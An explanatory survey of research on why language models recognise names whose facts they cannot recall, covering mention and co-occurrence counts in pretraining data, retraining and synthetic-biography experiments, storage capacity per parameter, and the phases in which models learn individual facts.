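# Why language models recognise names whose facts they do not know: how often names and facts appear in pretraining data

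## What does it mean to know a name but not the facts about its bearer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluently about a person, place or work and still get particular facts wrong. A fluent, confident answer that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination. Some hallucinations concern names that the model treats as familiar. For example, it may place a scholar in the right field but give the wrong birthplace. One explanation is that her name may appear thousands of times in the text the model learned from, while her birthplace appears beside it only a few times.

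### Training and recall

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputs new tokens one at a time (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In pretraining, the long first stage of learning, a training program feeds the model text, much of it from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training reduces the sum, over all positions in the text, of −log p(next token | preceding tokens).

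A trained model stores whatever it retains of its training text in its parameters. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as lossy compression, meaning that some of the information is lost. The paper also distinguishes knowledge from memorisation. A model knows that Paris is France's capital if it can use that fact in any wording, whereas being able to reproduce only one sentence about Paris is memorisation.

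Here, recall means producing the correct answer from the model's parameters alone, without consulting a document. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested recall in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by showing a model a few sample questions with their answers and then a new question, without any background text. Many current products can also search the web, but Li and Shi (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* that memory still determines what a model offers before a search or without one.

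A model's failure to recall a fact does not prove that the fact is missing from its parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares some failures to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person has stored the information but the question does not bring it to mind. A model can also answer when the fact is missing, because in pretraining it must always guess the next word, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes. Only later training teaches it to decline, and that training does not always succeed.

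### Entities, facts and counts

An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or work that a name refers to. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), where the object, Florence, is an attribute of the entity, Dante. The mention count is the number of training documents that name the entity. The co-occurrence count is the number of training documents, or of shorter stretches of text, that mention both the entity and the attribute.

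Researchers use the co-occurrence count as a rough stand-in for how often the text states the fact, because nobody can read trillions of tokens to check. Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 question-and-answer pairs and, for each pair, read one document containing both entities. A third of the documents had enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had relevant but insufficient information. At that rate, a co-occurrence count of 900 might correspond to about 300 statements of the fact.

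Estimates of how often a name and an attribute appear together also depend on how they are counted. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted within the fixed-length sequences used in training, because training often splits long documents and may separate a name from an attribute that appears later. Whole-document counts were slightly higher. Counts for variant names such as "U.S.A." and "United States" also need to be combined. *LMEnt* (2025) links each mention to the entity it refers to, which gives better estimates than matching strings.

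An exposure is one instance of the model training on a statement of the fact. Its effect is small and partly temporary. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the training data of an existing model. The probability of the correct words rose immediately, then fell back as training continued on other text. Recall therefore has to build up over repeated exposures.

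Most entities and facts are rarely repeated in pretraining data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which a few items appear very often and a long tail of others appears rarely. Even countries differ widely in frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times in the training text of OLMo-2, an openly documented family of models. The facts about a single entity can vary in the same way, with one or two appearing in nearly every article about it and dozens appearing in hardly any.

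### Why a name gets more training than a fact

Training a language model on the sentence "Students still read Dante" makes "Dante" a little more probable after similar openings. If the text continues, training also adjusts how the model uses the name to predict what follows. But the sentence contains no information about where Dante was born. "Dante was born in Florence" also trains the model on the name, and it trains the model to predict "Florence" after "Dante was born in".

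Zucchet and colleagues designed their experiments to measure that extra prediction. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current location), and measured knowledge only on the attribute tokens. Their baseline was an ideal model that predicts birthplaces from how common each one is in the whole population, without any information about individuals. Only a model that beats this baseline has learned something about particular people. Once the model has formed the internal routes that connect a name to its attributes, the error on an attribute token feeds back to the name tokens and adjusts what the model associates with them. Text with no attribute tokens doesn't produce this correction.

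Mentions of a name that omit a fact can still help a model guess it a little. If a name often appears among Italian words, an Italian birthplace is a better guess, even if no document gives the city. But in Kandpal and colleagues' data, more mentions of the name did not make up for missing statements of the fact. When the entity in the question and the entity in the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer tracked the number of documents naming the entity in the question.

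Mentions alone do affect a model's behaviour, however. Chan and colleagues asked models at many stages of training questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early on, the models tended to choose the country that had appeared more often in their training data, here France. Later they favoured either the first or the last country named in the question, and they began to answer by actual area only after that. The sequence appeared in small models the team trained and in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared for every task and size. These results show that a model can use a name's frequency before it has learned the relevant fact, but not that it has marked the name as known.

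### Unequal counts and unequal thresholds

The frequency explanation combines two claims that are easily confused. Both use a threshold, meaning a frequency below which a model rarely shows an ability and above which it usually does. A sharp threshold is a simplification, because accuracy rises gradually with frequency and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates recall to model size as well as to topic frequency.

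Let m be an entity's mention count, the number of pretraining documents that contain its name, and let c be its co-occurrence count with some attribute, the number that contain both the name and the attribute. By definition, c can never exceed m. Suppose that recognising a name and recalling a fact require the same number of documents, T. Then the name will be familiar and the fact missing whenever c < T ≤ m. Experiments are needed to show whether anything like T exists and how far c usually falls below m.

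The claim of unequal thresholds is that a model needs fewer exposures to recognise a name than to store a fact, so the threshold for names, T(name), is lower than the threshold for facts, T(fact). If so, a model could recognise a name without knowing the fact even when every document that names the entity also states the fact. The claim is intuitively plausible because a verdict of "familiar" or "unfamiliar" carries at most one bit of information, while picking one birthplace out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten. But the number of bits does not determine the number of exposures needed, so this argument does not establish how much sooner, if at all, a model would recognise the name.

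The literature does not always distinguish recognising a name from knowing facts about its bearer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of Polish language models, Brzezinka (2026) writes that earlier work on frequency predicts that models will recognise a name long before they can reliably give facts about its bearer. But the work he cites, including the study by Kandpal and colleagues, measured answers to questions, not recognition. If a name appears more often in pretraining data than the facts about its bearer, that difference alone would be enough to produce the order he describes.

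### An invented researcher

Suppose that 3,000 documents in a model's training text name Marit Oskendahl, an invented researcher. Of these, 900 also mention her employer and 15 mention her birthplace. For simplicity, assume that each of these mentions correctly states where she works or was born. The table gives the predictions for three questions about her under several invented thresholds.

| Assumed threshold, in documents | Is her name familiar? (3,000) | Where does she work? (900) | Where was she born? (15) |
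|---|---|---|---|
| 500 for names and facts alike | Yes | Correct | No recall |
| 2,000 for names and facts alike | Yes | No recall | No recall |
| 5,000 for names and facts alike | No | No recall | No recall |
| 100 for names, 500 for facts | Yes | Correct | No recall |
| 100 for names, 5,000 for facts | Yes | No recall | No recall |

"No recall" can mean that the model declines to answer or that it guesses a plausible city, perhaps a Norwegian one because her name looks Scandinavian. The guess will occasionally be right.

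A single threshold of 500 gives the same three answers as separate thresholds of 100 and 500. Because Oskendahl's counts fall from name to employer to birthplace, some single threshold can reproduce any set of answers that separate thresholds can produce. Finding that a model recognised her name, named her employer and missed her birthplace would therefore give no evidence about whether names need fewer exposures than facts.

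A colleague of hers would give a better test if only 40 documents named him and all 40 stated his employer. Because his two counts are equal, a single threshold predicts that the model will either recognise him and know where he works or do neither. If the thresholds are instead, say, 20 documents for recognising a name and 500 for learning a fact, the model should recognise his name but not know his employer. An experiment on whether the thresholds differ has to hold the two counts equal, or at least correct for the difference between them.

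### Three meanings of "knows the name"

Such an experiment also needs a definition of recognition, and researchers have used the word for quite different measurements.

The simplest way to measure whether a model knows a name is to test how easily it predicts the name's tokens. In *You are grounded!* (2020), the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 received only a given name and predicted the surname of a prominent person in all but one case. For Clinton, Trump and Sanders, the probability was well over 50%. Next-token training directly teaches a model to predict names, but the model can do this from spelling patterns as well as from familiarity with the entity. *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition* (2021) gives the example of L'Hospitalet-près-l'Andorre, a place name in which GPT-2 gave the final "s" of "près" a probability of 0.993. A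 model that has learned some French spelling could make that prediction without having seen any mention of the village.

Other researchers have looked for a familiarity signal, meaning internal activity that separates names the model treats as known from names it treats as unknown. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of input. At the last token of a name, they found some features that respond almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activates the leading known-entity feature, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activates the leading unknown-entity feature.

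In that study, an entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and the team discarded everything in between. The search therefore selected features that track successful recall. A name the model recognised would still have gone into the unknown group if the model got all the tested facts wrong. Brzezinka instead sorted names into famous, real but obscure, and fabricated. This comes closer to testing recognition alone, though fame is only a rough guide to how often a name appears in the training text. The difference between recognition and recall matters for explaining hallucination, because Anthropic's account of its model Claude includes cases where the signal for a known entity activates for a name the model knows nothing else about.

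The remaining way to measure recognition is to ask the model whether it knows the person. In October 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three commercial models this question and told them not to guess. The models answered yes for between 93% and 99% of 995 widely read-about public figures. They also answered yes for some of the made-up names used as controls: 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of those answers may be less mistaken than they look, because Wang and Song screened out only the names of notable people, so a made-up name could still belong to a minor figure.

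Li and Shi also tried self-report and concluded that a model's answer follows how well known an entity is in general more closely than what that particular model can recall. Their main measure credited recognition only when a model supplied a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the question. This excludes bluffing, but a model that can recognise a name and recall nothing about its bearer also scores zero, so the measure cannot detect the case that the claim of unequal thresholds predicts.

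## How does recall rise with the number of documents that contain a fact?

Recall is the easier half of the frequency explanation to test, because the test needs only a set of questions with known answers and a count of the training documents relevant to each. The count is hard to get because training corpora run to hundreds of gigabytes and simple string searches miscount names. Kandpal and colleagues ran this test on models that are now several generations old, and later studies still use their method.

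### Counting pairs in the training text

The team ran an entity linker, a program that matches stretches of text to entries in a database of entities, over 2.1 terabytes of text. The text came from Wikipedia and four larger corpora used to train language models: the Pile, C4, OpenWebText and the English part of ROOTS. For every entity, the program stored a list of the documents that name it. The co-occurrence count for two entities is the number of documents that appear on both lists.

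The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. The linker found an answer entity for each question. If the question named several entities, the team kept the one that shared the most documents with the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the pair is Dante and Florence. The team discarded questions whose pair shared no documents, since a count of zero probably meant that the linker had made a mistake. The curves therefore start at one document and don't show accuracy for facts that never appeared.

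The hand check described earlier suggests that these counts are roughly three times too high on average. If they were too high by the same factor at every frequency, the error would shift the curve along a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. The sample of 300 documents is too small to tell us much about whether the factor differs between rare and common pairs.

### From ten documents to ten thousand

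BLOOM is a family of open multilingual models with between 560 million and 176 billion parameters, trained on ROOTS. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions whose question and answer entities appeared together in about 10 documents, and above 55% of those whose entities appeared together in about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The GPT-Neo models, trained on the Pile, followed the same pattern, as did both families on Natural Questions. Accuracy also rose with model size, and the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest on questions whose entities appeared together in more than 100,000 documents.

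If recall rises ten points with each tenfold increase in documents, a corpus five times as large with the same mix of content would add only about seven points. Switching to a different corpus would not help much either, because a fact that is rare in one large collection of text is usually rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by co-occurrence count in each of their five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

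The main weakness of these counts is that a document can mention Dante and Florence without connecting them. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) addressed this in *NanoKnow*. They used nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on an open corpus of 97 million educational web documents. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents, kept those containing the answer, and had another language model judge whether the surrounding passage answered the question. In nanochat models of about 2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. A 561-million-parameter version showed no rise, but it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly.

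One of the larger models scored 0.8% on Natural Questions items for which the search found no document with the answer, and about 20% on those for which it found at least one. Counting irrelevant documents therefore does not fully explain the rise in recall. However, the search stopped at 100 documents, so the study does not cover the range from 100 to 100,000, where many of the TriviaQA questions lie.

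### When the name is common and the pair is rare

Kandpal and colleagues also tried two simpler counts, the number of documents that name the entity in the question and the number that name the answer. Across all the questions, accuracy rose with both counts, as it did with the co-occurrence count. But neither count tracked accuracy among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

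Their explanation is that common entities appear more often alongside other entities. Dante is named in more documents than a minor poet, so more documents mention him with Florence than mention the minor poet with his birthplace. Across the full set of questions, the mention count predicts accuracy because it rises and falls with the co-occurrence count. Among questions whose co-occurrence count is close to zero, the mention count no longer predicts accuracy.

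These questions have c below 5, while m can range from a handful to a very large number. In these data, a large m did not make up for a tiny c, as we would expect if unequal counts explain why models miss facts about familiar names.

This comparison could miss a small benefit from extra mentions. Accuracy is low when pairs are this rare, so there is little variation for any count to explain, and one to four shared documents may contain only one real statement of the fact, or none. The comparison also doesn't show whether extra mentions help or hurt when a hundred documents state the fact. The team tested recall, not recognition, so the result is not evidence about whether names need fewer exposures than facts.

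Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, repeated the entity linking for newer open models, including OLMo 2, but counted names, not pairs. They compared an entity's total mention count with the count for the exact form of its name used in the question. Both counts correlated with accuracy. After they controlled for the exact-form count, the correlation between total mentions and accuracy was only about 0.06 to 0.20, partly because the two counts overlap heavily.

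That small remainder suggests that text about "Pelé" helps a little with questions about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", the same footballer's full name. In a preliminary test of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of question pairs. Abbreviations such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially unreliable. A high mention count can therefore include forms of the name under which the model fails to recall the fact.

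### Removing the documents and training again

Rare facts may differ from common ones in ways other than their counts. To test whether the documents themselves matter, Kandpal and colleagues first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, an English web corpus. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of co-occurrence counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document that contained the pair for any of these questions. This removed about 30% of the corpus, and they trained a second model on what was left.

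Both models did poorly on questions that had few documents to begin with, and the difference between them was small. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many. This supports a causal link between document count and recall, because each question's wording, subject and number of plausible answers are the same for both models and only the training text has changed.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The team therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had removed. This doesn't remove the effect of shorter training, but a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on well-documented facts. The difference grew with the number of documents, as expected, since the first model got few questions about rare facts right and so had little accuracy to lose on them.

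The team deleted whole documents, which is a more important limitation for the question of names. Each deletion removed the pair along with every other fact and every mention of the name in that document. The experiment shows that documents containing the pair improve recall, but it does not separate the effect of the pair from that of the other mentions of the name. A suitable control would delete the same number of documents that name the entity but not the attribute.

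The second model would also have been useful for studying recognition, but the team did not test this. Dante would still appear in many of the remaining documents, but never with Florence. If the model still treated such names as familiar, that would show fairly directly that a name can stay familiar to a model when the fact about it is lost.

### Are rare questions simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues used human scores to argue that the curves reflect exposure and not the difficulty of questions about obscure subjects. They took items from Natural Questions that five people had each answered, and marked each person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest shared documents, where the models did worst.

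However, these people could read the background text, so they did not have to recall the facts. The team suspects that they did well on rare questions partly because Wikipedia articles on rare entities are shorter. When GPT-Neo models received the relevant paragraph, their accuracy fell as the document count rose, as it did for people. The rare questions are therefore no harder to understand, but they could still be harder to answer from memory for some reason other than rarity.

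People answering from memory seem to have more trouble with rare material. In *What makes domain knowledge difficult?*, Ludewig, Alscher and colleagues (2022) gave 250 German school students 99 multiple-choice questions about politics. Questions were harder when their words were rarer in film and television subtitles. The students may have had fewer chances to learn the rarer material, but its ideas may also have been more complex or its wording harder. Human scores therefore can't show whether rare facts are harder in themselves.

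Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, tried to control for difficulty. A question about which side of the road a country drives on has two possible answers, whereas one about the name of someone's child has about 800,000 in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The team built two sets with the same number of questions of each type, one covering entities with 15 to 100 facts in Wikidata and the other covering entities with fewer than three. GPT-3 scored 26.5% on the first set and 22.1% on the second. The remaining difference is small and the data are noisy. When the team checked 100 answers marked wrong in the second set, only 45 were straightforwardly wrong. The number of facts in Wikidata is also only a rough guide to frequency in training text.

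There is some evidence that the questions people find hard are not always the ones models find hard. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared people with models on French quiz questions graded from beginner to expert. On the six topics that models found hardest, people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models stayed near chance even on beginner questions. Selecting these topics guaranteed low model scores overall, but not similar scores on easy and hard questions. The paper suggests that the models had seen too little text on these topics, but this part of the study did not count how much there was.

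The retraining experiment is better evidence against the sceptic's objection than any of these comparisons, because it tested two models with different training text on the same questions.

### Popularity and model size

Most developers do not publish their training text, so many researchers use a substitute for document counts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they generated from Wikidata facts of 16 types, with many obscure subjects. For almost every type of fact, the models answered correctly more often when the subject was more popular. Across individual questions, the correlation between popularity and correctness ranged from roughly 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for GPT-3.

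PopQA measures popularity by page views, which reflect interest in an entity rather than how often the training text states a given fact about it, so it cannot separate the effect of mention counts from that of co-occurrence counts. Recall also depended on the type of fact. Models often named the right country whether or not the subject was popular, probably because they could guess it from the subject's name. Authors and film directors are much harder to guess, and the larger models did poorly on these questions overall, with accuracy that depended more on popularity.

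Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. The two teams meant different things by "rare". Kandpal and colleagues counted a question from Natural Questions as rare if its question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than 100 documents. Mallen and colleagues suspected that standard question sets like this one mostly concern popular entities, so they built PopQA to include more of the less popular ones.

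Even the more positive trend implied enormous models. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on rare questions. The introduction to their paper gives one quadrillion, or 10^15. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, they are best taken as a sign that accuracy rises slowly with model size.

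The basic trend still holds. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. The fit is probably closer than it would be for unselected questions, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

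Li also found that accuracy at each level of obscurity follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, and that the seven curves add up to something close to a straight line. If BLOOM was at the bottom of such a curve on rare questions, extending its line would overestimate the model size required.

*Predictable Confabulations* combines size and frequency in one formula. The team asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. They fitted

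quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explained 60% of the variance across 16 models. It implies that a larger model can reach the same quality on a rarer topic. But S is a loose stand-in for exposures to a fact, because additional papers on a topic usually introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones.

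### The same facts in twelve languages

All of these studies tested finished models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed one model, OLMo-7B, as it trained. The study tested saved copies of the model, from the start of training to step 400,000 (about 1.7 trillion tokens), on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. It measured a fact's frequency in each language by counting the documents in the training corpus that contained both the subject and the object as written in that language.

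In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly by step 50,000 and improved little after that. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and its probability of recall was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but it was 0.95 by step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000. Merullo and colleagues likewise found that fact frequency predicts recall in English.

The correlation of 0.93 is between frequency and the share of facts recalled at each frequency. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual facts, so frequency predicts whether the model will recall a single fact less well than 0.93 suggests. The correlation also pools all 12 languages, so some of it may arise because English has both higher counts and higher accuracy than most of the others.

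Liu and colleagues also tested how well frequency predicts recall of individual facts. For each language, they chose the frequency cut-off that worked best, predicting that the model would recall every fact at or above it and fail to recall every fact below it. These predictions were correct for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language. For comparison, the table shows how often the same prediction for every fact would be correct, calculated from the team's error counts. Those counts exclude facts written identically in two or more of the languages.

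| Language | Best cut-off, in documents | Facts recalled | Cut-off rule correct | Same prediction for every fact correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 19 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 5 | 53.3% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Russian | 201 | 31.0% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 17.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Of the 12 languages, Spanish shows the largest improvement, about five points. In English, the rule correctly classifies only four more of the 914 facts than predicting success every time. Frequency clearly affects the odds of recall, but a single cut-off does little to predict which facts this model will get right. Most of the rule's errors in English were the 156 facts above the cut-off that the model still missed. The team suggests that the model may have needed more exposure to these facts or been sensitive to the question's wording. Some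 of the shared documents may also never have stated the fact.

Outside English, the more striking exceptions were rare facts that the model got right. In Arabic, 209 of the 210 facts it recalled were below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, where the fact appeared often enough in English text that the model could also produce it in Arabic. As evidence, they found that the model's internal activity for the Arabic and English versions of a question was more similar when it recalled the rare fact than when it did not.

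Guessing may account for some of these successes, since many involved continents and religions, where there are only a few possible answers. The team also did not alter the training text, so they could not test directly whether removing the English documents would remove the Arabic answers. If the model did transfer these facts from English, they were rare only in Arabic, and their recall does not show that the model can learn a fact from a few exposures.

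## How many exposures does it take to store a fact?

To count exposures exactly, researchers train models on facts about invented people. They write every sentence about these people, so they know how often the training text states each fact, and a correct answer cannot come from an uncounted web page.

### Biographies of invented people

Most of these experiments follow a design that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2023 and describe in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). A program gives each person a unique name from 160 million possible combinations and draws the attributes at random, so they can't be predicted from the name. It then writes a short biography, choosing one of 50 phrasings for each attribute and shuffling the sentences, so that a person can appear a thousand times without any paragraph being repeated.

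The varied wording is essential. When each person had only one biography with fixed wording, models could reproduce the text but almost never answer questions about it, even after further training on the question format.

Zucchet and colleagues wrote 25 phrasings for each attribute and set aside a different five for testing each person. All 25 phrasings therefore appear in the training data, but a person's five test phrasings appear only with other people's names. Each sentence gives the name and the type of attribute before the answer, so the team could test recall by checking whether the model predicted every token of the answer.

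Researchers still use this method, and some now mix the biographies with ordinary web text. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) counts a fact as recalled only if the model gives the exact answer in at least four of five templates. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) groups invented people by number of exposures, with one group appearing only eight times. It reports that pretraining with four-bit arithmetic slows the learning of rare facts.

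Experiments with more natural documents are harder to control. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on news articles, blog posts and other documents about made-up events. The models learned the facts better from these than from compact fact sheets, although they memorised the sheets almost word for word. There were also fewer sheets, so each was repeated more often, and wording was not the only difference. Accuracy also rose on questions about events that the team had left out of training, so some of the improvement came from learning what such documents are like. Randomly drawn attributes avoid this problem, because researchers know exactly how well a model could do by guessing.

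### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured in bits how much a model had learned. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. The table shows this calculation for one of their invented people. It omits the working city because the employer determines it.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
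|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Partial knowledge counts too. If a model gives the right birth city a probability of one in four, two bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has learned 5.64 of the 7.64 bits.

The team trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on populations of different sizes. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models for each population stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. At 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

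At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 200 million bits. Each person takes up 47.6 bits for the attributes and about 5.4 more for the name, since the model must also learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to real members of the population. At about 53 bits per person, the model has room for 3.8 million people. At 1 bit per parameter, it has room for about 1.85 million. Names take up only about a tenth of the storage, but we can't infer from this how many exposures a model needs to learn them.

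### Why these figures are not a minimum

The two figures describe the most a model can store after a given number of exposures, not how many exposures it needs before it can recall a single fact. A model with spare capacity can learn nearly all the facts in its training data. At 1,000 exposures, models whose training facts amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter recalled them almost perfectly, and Allen-Zhu and Li report the same pattern, at a lower capacity, in their other settings.

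Zucchet and colleagues' models had far more capacity relative to the facts they had to learn. In one run, a model with 44 million parameters trained on facts about 83,000 people, which amounted to roughly a tenth of a bit per parameter. It saw about 25 biographies per person (16,000 steps of 128 biographies each) and answered 97.7% of the test items correctly. In another run, some people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the facts about the frequent people well but reached only about 50% accuracy on the others, who each had about 11 biographies. The two runs differed in more than the number of exposures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of exposures on accuracy. But they show that a small model can learn a fact from a few dozen exposures under favourable conditions.

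The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on how much other rare information the model is learning at the same time. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which only one eighth of the text concerned the people they tested. The other seven eighths described people drawn from a population of 100 million, so large that most of them appeared at most once. After 100 exposures to each tested fact, the models stored about 20 times less information about the tested people than they did without this extra text. With 300 exposures they stored 3 times less, and with 1,000 they stored 1.3 times less, than models given 100 exposures and no extra text. When the extra text instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, it did not reduce how much the models stored about the tested people.

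In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) mixed short documents stating invented facts, such as that Neltis is a podcast about the business of coffee, into the ordinary web text used to train models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%. Most of the rise came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000. Choosing from four options is easier than producing an answer unaided, so these models may need more exposures to recall a fact.

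In models trained on web text, recall also rises gradually with the number of exposures. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no definite moment when a model learns a fact, and so treats recall as a function of the number of encounters. The effect of exposure varies between facts. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents relevant to a fact generally helps a model learn it but does not guarantee success, and that removing them does not always prevent learning.

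### From averages to individuals

Zucchet and colleagues tracked recall throughout training and found three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learns how attribute values are distributed across the population. It learns that a city follows "was born in" and how common each city is, but not who was born where.

At the end of this phase, its error matches that of the ideal model described earlier, which has no information about individuals. This no-knowledge baseline equals the entropy of the attribute values, the average number of bits needed to specify one. It is log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits, for 800 equally likely birthplaces, and about 9.8 bits averaged over all six attributes.

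The error then stays at the baseline, sometimes for a large part of training. During this plateau, the model gets almost no attributes right. In the third phase, the error falls below the baseline as the model learns which attributes belong to which people. The same three phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a model that used recurrence instead of attention.

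The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the population, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000 people. Each training step contained the same number of biographies, so doubling the population halved how often each person appeared. Each person therefore appeared roughly the same number of times before the plateau ended, whatever the population. This fits one of the team's explanations, that a model must be trained on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the person's attributes stay the same.

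However, not everyone has to appear that often. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more frequently than others, apparently because the model could learn from the frequent people how to retrieve attributes and then use the same method for the rest. Training on a small group first had a similar benefit, and a model trained this way learned 128,000 people to 94.9% accuracy from an average of 16 biographies each. A large language model has presumably learned to retrieve facts about famous people long before it encounters most obscure ones, so the length of the plateau in these experiments is a poor guide to how many exposures a model needs to learn an obscure person's birthplace.

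### Grouping a name and fetching a fact

To find out what changes during the plateau, the team looked at attention, which lets a language model draw information from earlier positions in the text. Earlier research had suggested that recall takes three steps. First, an early attention layer gathers information from all the tokens of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act as a memory and supply what the model associates with that name. Finally, a later attention layer retrieves the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

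To test whether attention was holding the model back, the team trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different stages. They restarted training from the original parameters, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of a saved copy given the same text. The new model could still learn everything except these patterns.

Attention patterns copied from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "was born in", and largely ignored the name, so its errors on attributes did little to correct what it associated with each person.

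The transplants show that attention patterns limit the speed of learning, but not which patterns matter, so the team measured where attention went. Attention from the last token of a name to its other tokens developed within a few hundred steps. When the model was about to predict an attribute, its attention to the name increased throughout the plateau. The model therefore began to combine the tokens of a name well before it could retrieve facts about the person.

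A model can combine "Marit" and "Oskendahl" into one representation whether or not that combination appeared in its training data, so grouping the tokens of a name is not the same as recognising it. Recognition also requires the model to process names that appeared in training differently from names that did not, and the familiarity features found in trained models appear to provide this difference. Zucchet and colleagues did not test for such a difference at this early stage, so their result does not show that recognition arrives before recall.

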